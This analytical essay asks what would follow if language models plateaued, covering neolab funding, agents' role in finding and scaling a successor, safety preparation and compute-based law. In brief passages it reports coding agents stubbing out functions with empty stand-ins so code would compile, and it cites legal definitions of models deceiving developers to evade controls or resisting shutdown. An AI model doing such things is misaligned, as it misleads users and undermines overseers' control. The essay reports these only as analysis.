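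The six labs differ widely in how far they have moved from language models. Ineffable and LeCun's AMI Labs are trying to replace them. David Silver, who founded Ineffable after leading DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, thinks LLMs are limited because they learn from what people already know. He compares human data to a fossil fuel and wants systems that keep learning from their own experience. Mirendil and Discovery Loop are trying to automate the research that the field already does, and Mirendil's agents run partly on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If LLMs stopped improving, Mirendil's tools would too, although the company might still use them to look for something better.

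Flapping Airplanes falls somewhere in between. Its name refers to the cues its founders think AI should take from biology, and a model that could learn from far less data might count as a new paradigm. But one of the founders has told Bloomberg that the business case is getting more out of scarce chips and data, which would be just as useful to a company that sells LLMs. Outsiders also disagree about what it is building. Radical Ventures groups it with labs that work on "energy-based" models, which score whole candidate answers instead of writing them one word at a time.

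SSI, which has more than half the money, is the hardest to classify. When Nvidia invested, Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up", according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever’s AI venture*. Nvidia had seen the research and was willing to invest. If he is right, SSI may already have finished its discovery phase and started scaling up, in about two years and without a plateau. Nobody outside has been able to check, and Nvidia, which sells the chips, gains from the deal even if the research fails.

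Excluding SSI, the money clearly backing a different kind of AI totals about $2.1 billion, at AMI Labs and Ineffable. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spend about that much on capital projects every day. Still, $2.1 billion is a lot for small-scale research. Radical Ventures calculates that OpenAI and Anthropic together raised only $5.3 billion in the seven years before ChatGPT.

The two labs' spending supports the view that a successor could use existing hardware. Ineffable chose Nvidia's newest GPUs, Vera Rubin, on Google Cloud (Adshead 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*). SSI will use the same chips to increase its compute tenfold. The hardware lottery partly explains these choices, since investors who make or rent out GPUs are likely to favor ideas that run on them.

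### Whether the neolabs would survive a plateau

All of this money arrived in a boom. Investors in early 2026 were looking for the next OpenAI, according to Mint's *These billion-dollar AI startups have no products, no revenue & eager investors*, and American AI startups had raised a record $222 billion the year before. A plateau would arguably send more money to the neolabs, because many of their backers are betting that LLMs will hit a ceiling. It would prove those backers right when the frontier labs had the least to offer new investors.

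That argument assumes that the backers would still have money to invest. Radical Ventures finds that Nvidia has made more neolab investments than any venture firm, and Nvidia's cash comes from selling chips, mostly for LLMs. Google has backed both Ineffable and Mirendil. If a plateau cut chip orders and cloud profits, the alternatives' richest backers would have less to invest just as the alternatives became more attractive. Computing also takes well over half of a typical neolab's budget, so the labs would need to raise money again within a few years, perhaps after investors had turned against AI companies in general.

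Most neolabs may fail in any case. In an article that Low (2026) reposted, Ashu Garg, a partner at the venture firm Foundation Capital, expects the vast majority to produce something only slightly better than what exists. Neolabs also struggle to keep staff. Three founders of Thinking Machines, another neolab, left within a few months, two for OpenAI and one for Meta. These departures suggest that people leaving neolabs would join larger AI companies. In Radical Ventures' middle scenario, a larger company buys a struggling lab for its researchers. They would then stay in AI but might have to work on LLMs again.

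### How narrow the field has become

If few people now work on alternatives, a plateau would leave the field with few ideas to switch to. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos tried to measure this by sorting AI preprints by topic and calculating how diverse the mix was each year. Diversity had stopped growing in the years before 2020, even though the number of papers was rising fast. Papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than papers from universities, concentrated on deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing, and received more citations.

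Companies have since become more important. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that about 70% of new AI PhDs went to work in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. Together, the two studies suggest that people have moved to the places where research is least varied. Neither covers the period since ChatGPT, when the pressure to work on LLMs became much stronger, or the recent growth of neolabs.

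These measurements fit the complaint that LLMs have crowded out other ideas, but a count of topics in published papers misses whatever companies keep secret, and SSI publishes nothing. It also doesn't show whether the neglected topics were any good. Because the whole field has grown so much, more people may now work on a minority approach even if its share has shrunk.

### Which skills would carry over

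Researchers can change subject quickly when they have a reason to. Movva, Balachandar and colleagues (2023), in *Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research*, examined about 17,000 preprints on LLMs. Half of the first authors in 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, had come from parts of computer science other than language processing. If a successor did something as striking, researchers would probably rush to it in the same way, joined by thousands of engineers who had trained large networks professionally.

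The engineers' experience would be most useful in scaling up a successor. Finding faulty chips and diagnosing unstable training runs are much the same for any large neural network. Labs also learned to build simulators and check answers automatically for reasoning models, and those skills would suit a successor that learned from experience.

*The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin, Stein and colleagues, 2025) examined millions of scientific papers and patents and found that the further people moved from their previous work, the less influential their new work was. This penalty has grown over the past five decades. It also appeared when an outside event, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, drew people into a new area, and a plateau in LLMs would be a roughly similar event. The study measured influence, mainly through citations, rather than how fast a field advances when many people enter it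 at once, so a successor wouldn't necessarily develop slowly. But the findings do suggest that a transformer expert would lose little influence by moving to another deep-learning architecture and a lot by moving to modeling the cortex.

The neolabs' hiring fits this pattern. Over 40 neolab founders came from DeepMind, more than from the other three frontier labs combined. Radical Ventures connects this with the fame of DeepMind's work on games and protein structure, which did not grow out of language models. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the six include DeepMind veterans and that the company plans to use the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. So the first people to work on a non-LLM successor may be specialists who were already close to it, with the much larger LLM workforce joining once there is something to scale up. In that case,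 the talent inherited from language models would help more with scaling up a successor than with finding one.

The search for a successor would be most at risk if investors withdrew. Neural networks survived when they were unfashionable in the 1990s and 2000s largely because a few researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, had university posts that let them continue the work with little money. Today most new AI PhDs go to companies, and neolabs are recruiting students who have not finished their degrees. Ben Spector, who co-founded Flapping Airplanes, took leave from his degree at Stanford. In a long slump, some researchers would return to universities and others would take well-paid jobs in finance or ordinary software. Those working on the least commercial ideas would probably have the most trouble finding anyone to pay them.

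## Whether AI coding and research agents would shorten the search and the scale-up

If investors withdrew and engineers left the field after a plateau, a successor's developers could still rent AI agents. A small company can rent hundreds of them for a week. How much they would help depends on the task. Developing a successor requires finding an idea that works, writing new software or adapting existing software to a different system, and running large training jobs and repairing them when they fail. Agents already do much of the software work and a fair amount of the repair work, but the evidence that they can find important new ideas is weak.

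### Writing and porting the software

One well-documented test of AI-run software work comes from outside AI research. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes moving Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. The program had 535,496 lines of Zig, and Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew it well would need about a year to rewrite it.

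Instead Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, tried them on three of the 1,448 files, and then ran up to 64 copies of Claude at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the fixes. Within two minutes of starting the first full run, the agents were overwriting one another's work. Later, when Sumner asked for code that compiled, they replaced some of the functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. He corrected these problems mostly by changing the agents' instructions. Eleven days after the start, the Rust version passed Bun's whole test suite on every platform, at a cost of about $165,000. By Bun's own count, the rewrite broke 19 things that had worked before, all of which the team has since fixed.

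Sumner isn't a neutral witness, because Anthropic owns Bun and he used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. He says that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has run on the Rust version of Bun since June. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, supports this claim. He searched his own copy of Claude Code and found the number of an unreleased version of Bun.

Taking eleven days instead of a year is a 33-fold speed-up, but work continued after the eleven days, and the new version was still a preview when Sumner published his account 66 days after the start. Counting to that date gives a factor of about 5.5. A fair estimate is probably somewhere in between, since a human team would also have needed time for polishing.

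The agents had a finished program to copy and more than a million automatic checks that did not depend on the programming language. A successor's developers would often lack both. A new learning algorithm has no finished version to copy, and a mistake in its code may only make it learn a little worse, which is hard to detect when nobody knows yet how well it should learn. But much of the surrounding software is more like Bun. Code that prepares data, runs simulators or divides work among chips has known requirements, and a program moved from one kind of chip to another should give nearly the same results as before.

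Agents can also write kernels, the small programs that carry out a single operation on an accelerator. In 2025 Google DeepMind described AlphaEvolve, in which an LLM proposes changes to a program, a computer scores each version, and the best ones become starting points for the next round. DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one kernel used in training its Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The total saving was much smaller because that kernel accounted for only a small part of the training time.

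*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that such gains are also limited. A kernel that already reaches half of a chip's top speed can at most double in speed. An unfamiliar method could gain far more, because nobody has tuned its software. If an agent can write the kind of specialized code that capsule networks needed in a few days, more unusual ideas will get a fair test. But good code can't make up for a chip whose memory is too slow for the method.

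### Running and repairing large training runs

The evidence on repairs comes mostly from the AI companies. OpenAI says its staff find coding agents especially good at troubleshooting its research systems. Several of its teams hold sessions to help researchers with broken experiments. Attendance at these sessions has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. OpenAI looked for signs that the questions had moved to another human-run channel and found none. It also reports a notable increase in the use of agents to monitor training runs.

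*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also provides some independent evidence. The researchers gave agents six days, GPUs and a research question, and left the engineering to them. In one run, four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, and the agent found the cause and fixed it. The agents used hundreds of GPU-hours, and the researchers had to repair only one bug, which was in the software that ran the agents. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

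These were small jobs, such as a nine-hour experiment on three GPUs. A frontier run uses tens of thousands of chips for months, and its failures can be much harder to trace. Cunningham and colleagues summarize the companies' own tests, in which models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but the models solved few complex debugging problems. In July 2026 OpenAI also advertised that its GPT-5.6 Sol model had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page safety report on the model doesn't mention this. Labs have done that kind of training many times, but a new method would fail in ways that no manual or support channel had recorded.

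### Automated search over designs

Kirgis and colleagues list several projects in which agents look for improvements by themselves. A program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy repeatedly edits the training code of a small transformer and tests the result. The company Prime Intellect had agents search for faster ways to train a small language model, and reported that they beat its human baseline. In another project, agents working in parallel improved a technique for training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. In each case a computer could score every attempt, and the agents were improving the training of a kind of AI that already existed.

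Automated search can test thousands of designs and still miss a better one outside the family it explores. In 2015 Rafal Jozefowicz, Wojciech Zaremba and Ilya Sutskever tested more than ten thousand variants of recurrent networks, the family that includes the LSTM, and found one that beat the LSTM on some tasks. Two years later a group at Google published the transformer, which does not use recurrence.

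Google's AutoML-Zero (2020) searched much more widely. It assembled learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations and rediscovered small neural networks trained by backpropagation. So a search can in principle find a different way of learning, at least when the problem is tiny and the answer is simple. LLMs should make such searches more efficient, since they can propose sensible changes instead of random ones.

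Scoring the candidates is harder. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as when engineers make a finished model run faster, and least where it takes many, as in designing architectures. A search that scores only small tests would discard an architecture that does well only at a large size. Scoring large tests needs a lot of compute, which a plateau might leave available.

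### Open-ended research

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measured 3.1 working days of agent effort for every working day of human effort in its research organization. But people still set the priorities, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Over the previous six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully needed at least one human intervention.

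So the intern is not meant to find new ideas. OpenAI also wants to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reports that this system could set its own research questions and run experiments with less supervision.

Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude models made the ratings behind this figure, and people still supervised the work. Anthropic did not find a sustained doubling in its pace of progress. An earlier Anthropic result, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, concerns judgment more directly. It compared people's and Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project. Claude Mythos Preview came out ahead 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the 2025 models.

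Kirgis and colleagues tested whole projects instead of single decisions. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave the underlying question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 of model use and access to GPUs, and asked a researcher who had written the original to grade the result. Both researchers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. But they were impressed by the agents' reading of the literature and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

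The agents went wrong after that. They tried their most ambitious idea first, tested it on a small or artificial dataset, and dropped it when the test failed. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

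This pattern would be particularly damaging in a search for a successor, because new methods often do badly in their first small tests and somebody has to judge which failures are worth a second attempt. But the study covers only two papers, the graders knew that an AI had written what they read, and newer models have since come out, some of which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test. They say nobody knows how much of AI progress depends on open-ended research and how much on steadily improving a score, a task agents do well.

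### How much faster a whole project would go

Speeding up one part of a project helps only as much as that part matters. If agents speed up a share p of the work by a factor s, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p / s).

Suppose implementation takes 40% of a project's time and agents make it five times faster. Implementation then takes 8% of the original time, the other 60% is unchanged, and the project takes 68% as long as before, which makes it 1.47 times faster. Even if agents did the implementation instantly, the project would be only 1.67 times faster.

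| Share of the work that agents speed up | Five times faster | Twenty times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.47 | 1.61 | 1.67 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 4.17 | 5 |

The share of research work that agents can do matters more than how fast they do it. OpenAI says that the tasks agents are worst at will take up more of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. It also expects compute to limit progress more as other obstacles disappear. Most research compute goes to experiments, not to training the final product. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Agents can set up experiments faster than people can, but they can't make the chips finish them sooner.

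Agents are well suited to a successor's scale-up because so much of it is engineering. The earlier estimate for a lab that already has the chips was 14 to 19 months, made up of about four months of machine time and ten to fifteen months of other work. If agents did 40% of the other work five times faster, the scale-up would take 11 to 14 months. If they did 80% of it at the same speedup, it would take about eight to nine months. The saving would be three to ten months, but these assumptions are generous for a method nobody has run at a large scale.

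Agents could save more time on discovery than on scale-up, even though they are worse at discovery, because it may take much longer. Suppose people working without agents would need fifteen years to find a successor. If implementation were 40% of that work, agents would cut the time to about ten years. If it were 10%, the search would still take nearly fourteen. Implementation's actual share is unknown, and it would be small if researchers spend most of those years without a promising idea to implement.

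The formula also leaves out projects that nobody would have started. Sumner says he would never have stopped all other work on Bun for a year, so the realistic alternative was no rewrite. Agents might likewise let researchers test unfashionable ideas that no lab would have staffed. If good ideas are already known but neglected, this could shorten the search by more than the formula implies. But agents could end up quickly testing many bad ideas if the good ones are missing, as Sutskever believes.

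### Help from models that have stopped improving

Many forecasts of rapid AI progress assume that agents will get better as they do AI research, and that better agents will speed up the research further. A plateau would break this loop, because LLMs would remain about as helpful as they were when they stalled.

Cunningham and colleagues calculate how strong the loop would have to be to sustain acceleration without growth in staff or compute. They assume that doubling research effort would eventually double algorithmic efficiency, because research inputs and efficiency have both grown about threefold a year. In the data on Epoch's Capabilities Index, a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency corresponds to about 6.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 6.5 points would have to raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point (1 / 6.5).

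Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, after model capability had risen roughly 16 points since early 2025. That is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate, but also that the return on each point is rising. By their estimates, AI self-improvement wasn't self-sustaining even while LLMs were improving quickly. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that only part of the gain from a better model may turn into research productivity, and only after a delay. These productivity gains would soon stop if LLMs plateaued.

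But agents could still become more helpful in other ways. They would get cheaper as chips improved, so developers could run more of them. People would also get better at using them. At the start of 2026 the typical OpenAI researcher used coding agents only modestly, but by mid-August was using more than $600 worth a day at list prices. Sumner's rewrite relied on a Claude Code feature that coordinates many agents, and without it he would have had to build something similar himself.

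A plateau of the kind considered here could leave LLMs poor at research judgment while their coding continued to improve. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a case like this, where progress speeds up on tasks that are easy to check and hardly at all on the rest. They call a temporary version a "growth spurt", which ends when the parts of the work that AI can't improve hold back further progress. In the example of a project that is 40% implementation, better coding could raise the overall speed-up from 1.47 towards a limit of 1.67.

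Cunningham and colleagues also discuss evidence that many algorithmic improvements help only at a large training scale. If so, agents that found such improvements would be less useful to a successor that did not also inherit the large data centers.

### Whether language models would find their successor

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes disagrees with the objection that LLM agents, not people, will discover the next paradigm, making its arrival just another stage of AI doing AI research. He expects LLMs to help researchers as PyTorch (a software library for building neural networks), arXiv (a site where researchers post papers) and Google have, and he doesn't think they belong in a different category from these earlier tools.

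His reason, as he told Liron in early 2026, is that LLMs struggle more the further they go into territory that no person has explored and no training data covers. A new paradigm is by definition far into such territory. Byrnes acknowledges that he is not an expert on current agents. At the time of the interview he hadn't installed a coding agent, and he admitted that, if forced to guess beforehand, he would not have expected LLMs to become as capable as they had.

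The comparison with PyTorch fits part of the evidence well, because the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did all the engineering but made little progress on the research questions. But it may understate the agents' contribution, since PyTorch cannot run a week of experiments unattended or find out why four machines are crashing. A tool can also bring a discovery forward by years without discovering anything itself, as the fifteen-year example illustrates.

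Some people at the AI companies expect much more than tools. Cunningham and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without help will exist by the end of 2028. That successor need not be a new paradigm, because a system that trained the next LLM would satisfy his forecast and leave open whether LLMs will plateau.

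Cunningham and colleagues describe a more relevant route. An advanced but narrow system, optimizing only for a benchmark score, might find an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps updating its weights while in use. Such an algorithm would be close to what critics say LLMs lack, and it might be a new paradigm even if the system had no particular ability to invent paradigms. They present this as a possibility, not a forecast, and think it also plausible that research agents will remain worse at major breakthroughs than at improving scores.

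The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can reduce the search to a test that a computer can score. If LLMs have plateaued because they lack research judgment, they are unlikely to choose the right direction, but people could choose it for them by building a test of learning from experience and letting thousands of agents try to improve the score. The test would have to use little enough compute to run many times, and success on it at small scale would have to predict success at large scale. Designing a test that meets both conditions might be a large part of discovering the new paradigm.

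Byrnes also replies that he isn't sure he would care if LLMs did find the new paradigm, because he is concerned with what happens afterwards. But whether they can find it matters a great deal for when it arrives. If finding a successor takes human insight, the wait depends on a small number of people and their continued funding, whereas if agents can do the searching, it depends much more on how many chips are available to run them.

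## Whether a quiet period before a fast scale-up would lower the risk

If LLMs plateau and researchers take years to find a successor, people could use those years to prepare for it. How much that would help depends on what they can do before the successor exists, and on how quickly it becomes dangerous once it does.

### Two paths to the same date

Suppose that AI able to outperform people at essentially all intellectual work arrives in 2040. On a steady path, AI improves at an even pace from 2030. On a quiet path, it stays at its 2030 level for eight years while researchers look for a successor. The successor then makes the same total progress in two years. Two years is the top of Byrnes's range and slightly longer than the 14 to 19 months estimated earlier for a scale-up on existing chips.

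If the distance is divided into five equal levels of ability, people would have two years with systems at each level on the steady path and about five months on the quiet one. They need that time to notice a failure, find a fix and check that it works before more capable systems arrive.

Governments also need time to respond. California's law on the most capable AI models, SB 53, took almost nine months from proposal to enactment, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. In that time, AI would climb less than half a level on the steady path and almost two levels during the steep climb on the quiet path. California's emergency office must also publish a yearly summary of serious AI incidents. Officials would get about ten of these summaries during the steady climb and two during the steep one.

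Both paths last ten years, but on the quiet one most of that time passes before anyone can examine the system they are preparing for. That hardly matters for securing data centers or training inspectors, but it matters a lot for any safety method that people have to test on the system itself. If both paths end on the same date, the steady one is probably safer.

Another argument for the steady path, suggested by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, is that well-behaved AI systems could use up the available opportunities to gain power before a dangerous system appeared. These opportunities include badly secured computers, cheap chips and untried business ideas. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes calls them "free energy", following Yudkowsky and Christiano, but he doubts that using them up would be enough. He thinks that even after five years of moderately capable AI spread around the world, a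 far more capable system could outbid or defeat the rest. In his view, splitting the climb into three or five steps would still leave at least one step big enough for this to happen.

A real plateau would probably also delay human-level AI. Byrnes wants it to come later, other things being equal, because safety research is making progress but is nowhere near ready. He expects a fast scale-up whenever it happens, so for him a delay has almost no downside. Shulman and Sandberg argue that waiting makes the scale-up faster, because hardware accumulates in the meantime. Anyone who accepts their argument has to weigh the extra years of preparation against a faster scale-up.

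### Less public warning

Voters have paid attention to AI they can see. In an exit poll at the November 2026 US midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Byrnes notes that people had warned about AI in general terms since Alan Turing, 75 years earlier, but almost nobody listened until the warnings were about LLMs.

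He expects much less visible warning before a successor becomes dangerous. A group that needs little compute has no urgent need for revenue, and its engineers would do better to improve the current version than to prepare it for customers. He therefore thinks superintelligence may well arrive while its developers are still testing. If Greenblatt is right that a crude version will run on a large cluster more than a year before an efficient one exists, there would be more warning, at least for people inside the lab.

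LLMs might keep the public interested during a plateau. Crowell & Moring connects Congress's interest in cybersecurity to recent breaches by AI agents, and such breaches could continue even if the models stopped improving. But Byrnes worries that hostility to LLMs will help the people trying to replace them, who can tell campaigners that they dislike LLMs too. He says nearly everyone he can think of who is trying to replace LLMs describes the work in terms that suggest safety, such as "controllability" or "robustness". He considers them sincere but mistaken.

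The Civitas Institute draws a similar distinction when it argues about regulation. It warns that if California regulated world models (systems that learn how the physical world behaves) alongside chatbots, the country would lose innovations such as safer self-driving cars. That may be right about today's world models, but a blanket exemption would also cover one of the main candidates to succeed LLMs.

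### Preparing for a system nobody has built

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg warned in 2010 that if a breakthrough came suddenly after a long run of disappointing results, most societies would be unprepared. He suggested building institutions in advance so that researchers would recognize the risk and governments could limit arms races and the spread of the technology, perhaps even by deliberately slowing chip progress. But he thought this would be very hard, because most groups would not expect the breakthrough and so would have little incentive to maintain protections against it. A long plateau would put most groups in this position.

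Sandberg therefore also considered ways to avoid a late breakthrough. Researchers could try to remove the software obstacles now, so that AI arrived while hardware still limited it. He thought this was probably very hard, since somebody would already have done it if it were easy. They could also speed up the development of brain emulation, which means scanning and simulating a brain. He conceded that emulation might get stuck on neuroscience and end up with the same hardware overhang.

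Byrnes wants the successor to arrive later. He advises working on safety and on protocols for testing AI in isolation while the successor is still obscure or good only for toy demonstrations, because he thinks it will be too late afterwards. In his view, by the time the new systems could help with safety research, making them superintelligent would take only a little more work, while safety would still need difficult new ideas. He thinks a deliberate slowdown at that stage would gain months at best, and only if one group had a long lead, kept its secrets well and was willing to use its lead for testing.

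Byrnes believes people can start safety research now because they can study brains. Some of that work may be wasted if the successor is not brain-like. But he says in *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* that his research concerns a broader class of systems, which learn from rewards and plan with a learned model of the world. Such a system could use deep learning or something else, and he thinks the difference matters little for safety.

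Secrecy is a bigger problem. Detailed safety work on a new kind of AI may help somebody build it, which is why Byrnes keeps some of his ideas to himself. Few people could then check that part of the preparation.

### What would carry over from today's safety work

Experienced people would be the easiest resource to reuse, if they stayed in the field. General ideas about how goal-seeking systems go wrong would also remain useful, such as goal misgeneralization, in which a system learns a goal that matches its developers' wishes during training but departs from them in new situations. Byrnes thinks these older ideas will matter more for some possible successors than recent theories about text predictors.

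Inspectors and their legal powers could outlast the models they now inspect. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict access to them and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). In October it was reviewing answers about safety from more than 30 companies and drawing on a panel of 60 experts, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

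The tests would need more work. Byrnes expects a successor to keep learning while people use it, so it might lack a dangerous skill when tested and learn it later. Test results would go out of date faster than they do for an LLM whose weights stay fixed after training.

Incident reporting would transfer fairly well to a successor paradigm. SB 53 defines a critical incident mostly by what happened, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, so the definition could apply to any kind of AI. Developers must report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they find an imminent danger to life. Reporting is most useful when small incidents come well before large ones, which is less likely on the quiet path.

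Some of the most convenient safety methods depend on features specific to LLMs. Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading the steps the models write out in ordinary language. A system that planned without words would leave nothing comparable to read. LLMs have also learned from human text what people mean by honesty or harm, which developers can build on when they train a model to follow written rules. The brain-like system that Byrnes expects would lack that starting point.

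A commenter on Byrnes's 2023 essay questioned whether anyone should confidently expect an unknown algorithm to be hard to control. Byrnes replied that he had in mind a successor that relied much more on reinforcement learning, and that he thinks more reinforcement learning generally makes AI less safe.

| Safety resource | If the successor is another deep-learning system | If it is brain-like |
|---|---|---|
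| Experienced researchers | Nearly all their skills apply | General ideas apply, LLM experience much less |
| Inspectors with legal powers | Useful if the law covers the system | Useful if the law covers the system and they know it exists |
| Incident reporting | Useful | Useful, but perhaps with little time to learn from reports |
| Isolated test environments and computer security | Useful | Useful if a small group adopts them |
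| Reading the system's written reasoning | Works only if it reasons in words | Probably lost |
| Training that builds on human text | Works if the system first learns from text | Mostly lost |

### Legal thresholds based on compute

Whether the law would cover a successor depends largely on how much compute its training takes. Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a figure that was unchanged as of 27 July 2026. The developer must then test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations and counts later training stages as well as the original run.

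New York adopted California's wording in March 2026 and dropped a provision that had covered distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger one's output), according to the Center for Data Innovation. The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill that was still under revision in late November, also covers only developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

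| Successor | Training compute (FLOP) | EU line (10^25) | California line (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's example of an inefficient first version | 10^27 | 100 times above | 10 times above |
| As large as the biggest run in Epoch AI's 2025 estimates | 5 × 10^26 | 50 times above | 5 times above |
| Carlsmith's central figure for a human lifetime | 10^24 | 10 times below | 100 times below |
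| Byrnes's forecast | 2 × 10^22 | 500 times below | 5,000 times below |

A successor that needed very large runs would therefore come under both laws, though late in its development. If developers started at 10^22 FLOP and scaled up tenfold every three or four months, they would reach the European threshold after 9 to 12 months and California's after 12 to 16 months. They would reach 5 × 10^26 FLOP after 14 to 19 months, so regulators would have two to seven months' notice, depending on the law and the pace of scaling.

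Byrnes's successor would fall even below 10^23 FLOP, which Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* gives as the lowest level at which EU guidelines treat a model as general-purpose. The Commission can classify a model as a systemic risk on the basis of its abilities, whatever its compute, and can also change the compute threshold for systemic risk. However, many of the calls to change that threshold come from concern that it will cover too many models. In April 2026, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* reported that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold, which was based on the technology of 2023. A change made for that reason would presumably raise the threshold, leaving a small successor further below it.

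In California only the legislature can change the definition. According to the California Assembly (2025), lawmakers removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the bill covered and replaced it with yearly recommendations from a state department. They also excluded models below the compute threshold, while acknowledging in the law that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation. Incident reports for models below the threshold are voluntary.

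Other parts of the definitions could exclude a successor. SB 53 covers only models trained on "a broad data set", which might not describe a system that learned by acting in a simulator. Its strictest duties, including a published safety framework and regular reports on risks from internal use, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and most neolabs have few or no products. The EU's definition excludes models that developers use only for research or prototyping before putting them on the market, according to *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Byrnes expects the dangerous system to appear at that stage.

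Laws do not have to depend on training compute. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful AI, as governments regulate insurers. This would cover a successor of any scale from a frontier lab, but probably not one from a small group. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, defines the AI it targets by its abilities, such as speeding up AI research or continuing to run when a person tries to shut it down. That definition would cover systems built by any method, but inspectors would still have to find and test them in time.

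If Byrnes is right, the main difficulty would be detecting the quiet period. He thinks governments could hardly track training runs on ten or so H100s, and he considers regulating researchers who publish toy models so unlikely that it is not worth discussing. He does see small gains elsewhere, such as from governments announcing that companies may cooperate on safety without breaking antitrust law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for such a waiver in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*).

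### Pausing giant training runs

Byrnes's doubts about regulating compute go back to 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a pause on "giant AI experiments". He thought a pause would probably be good if the first transformative AI was going to be an LLM, but probably counterproductive if it was going to be something quite different. In that case the main obstacle was finding better algorithms, and he guessed that researchers who could not scale up would put more effort into this. He preferred to persuade researchers to stop publishing ideas that could lead to this other kind of AI, though he did not expect this to gain much time.

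One commenter replied that better LLMs help people write code and do research of every kind, including research on a successor, so a pause would be neutral or helpful. Byrnes agreed that this was one consideration and listed others. A pause might reduce the profits that companies reinvest in research, and some algorithmic discoveries might require very large runs. On the other hand, giant runs might distract researchers from new ideas, and a pause would let more groups afford to compete at the leading edge. He concluded, without great confidence, that a pause would probably speed up algorithmic progress.

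The commenter's argument is stronger now than it was in 2023, because AI agents do far more research engineering. But people would keep their existing agents during a pause on larger runs, so the pause would prevent only further improvements. Reasoning models also made large gains from a new training method that took relatively little extra compute, which supports Byrnes's view that researchers can make a lot of progress without much larger runs.

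They also disagreed about the political effects of a pause. Byrnes thought a first pause might make later ones easier to arrange, or might teach people to associate pauses with overreacting to nothing. The commenter thought organizers could avoid the second outcome by saying in advance what the pause was for and using it to produce visible safety research.

If the successor does need giant training runs, a limit on their size would be useful during the scale-up, provided it was still in force. Governments would have to keep the limit through years when AI seemed to be making no progress, and Sandberg doubted that people would maintain protections under those conditions.
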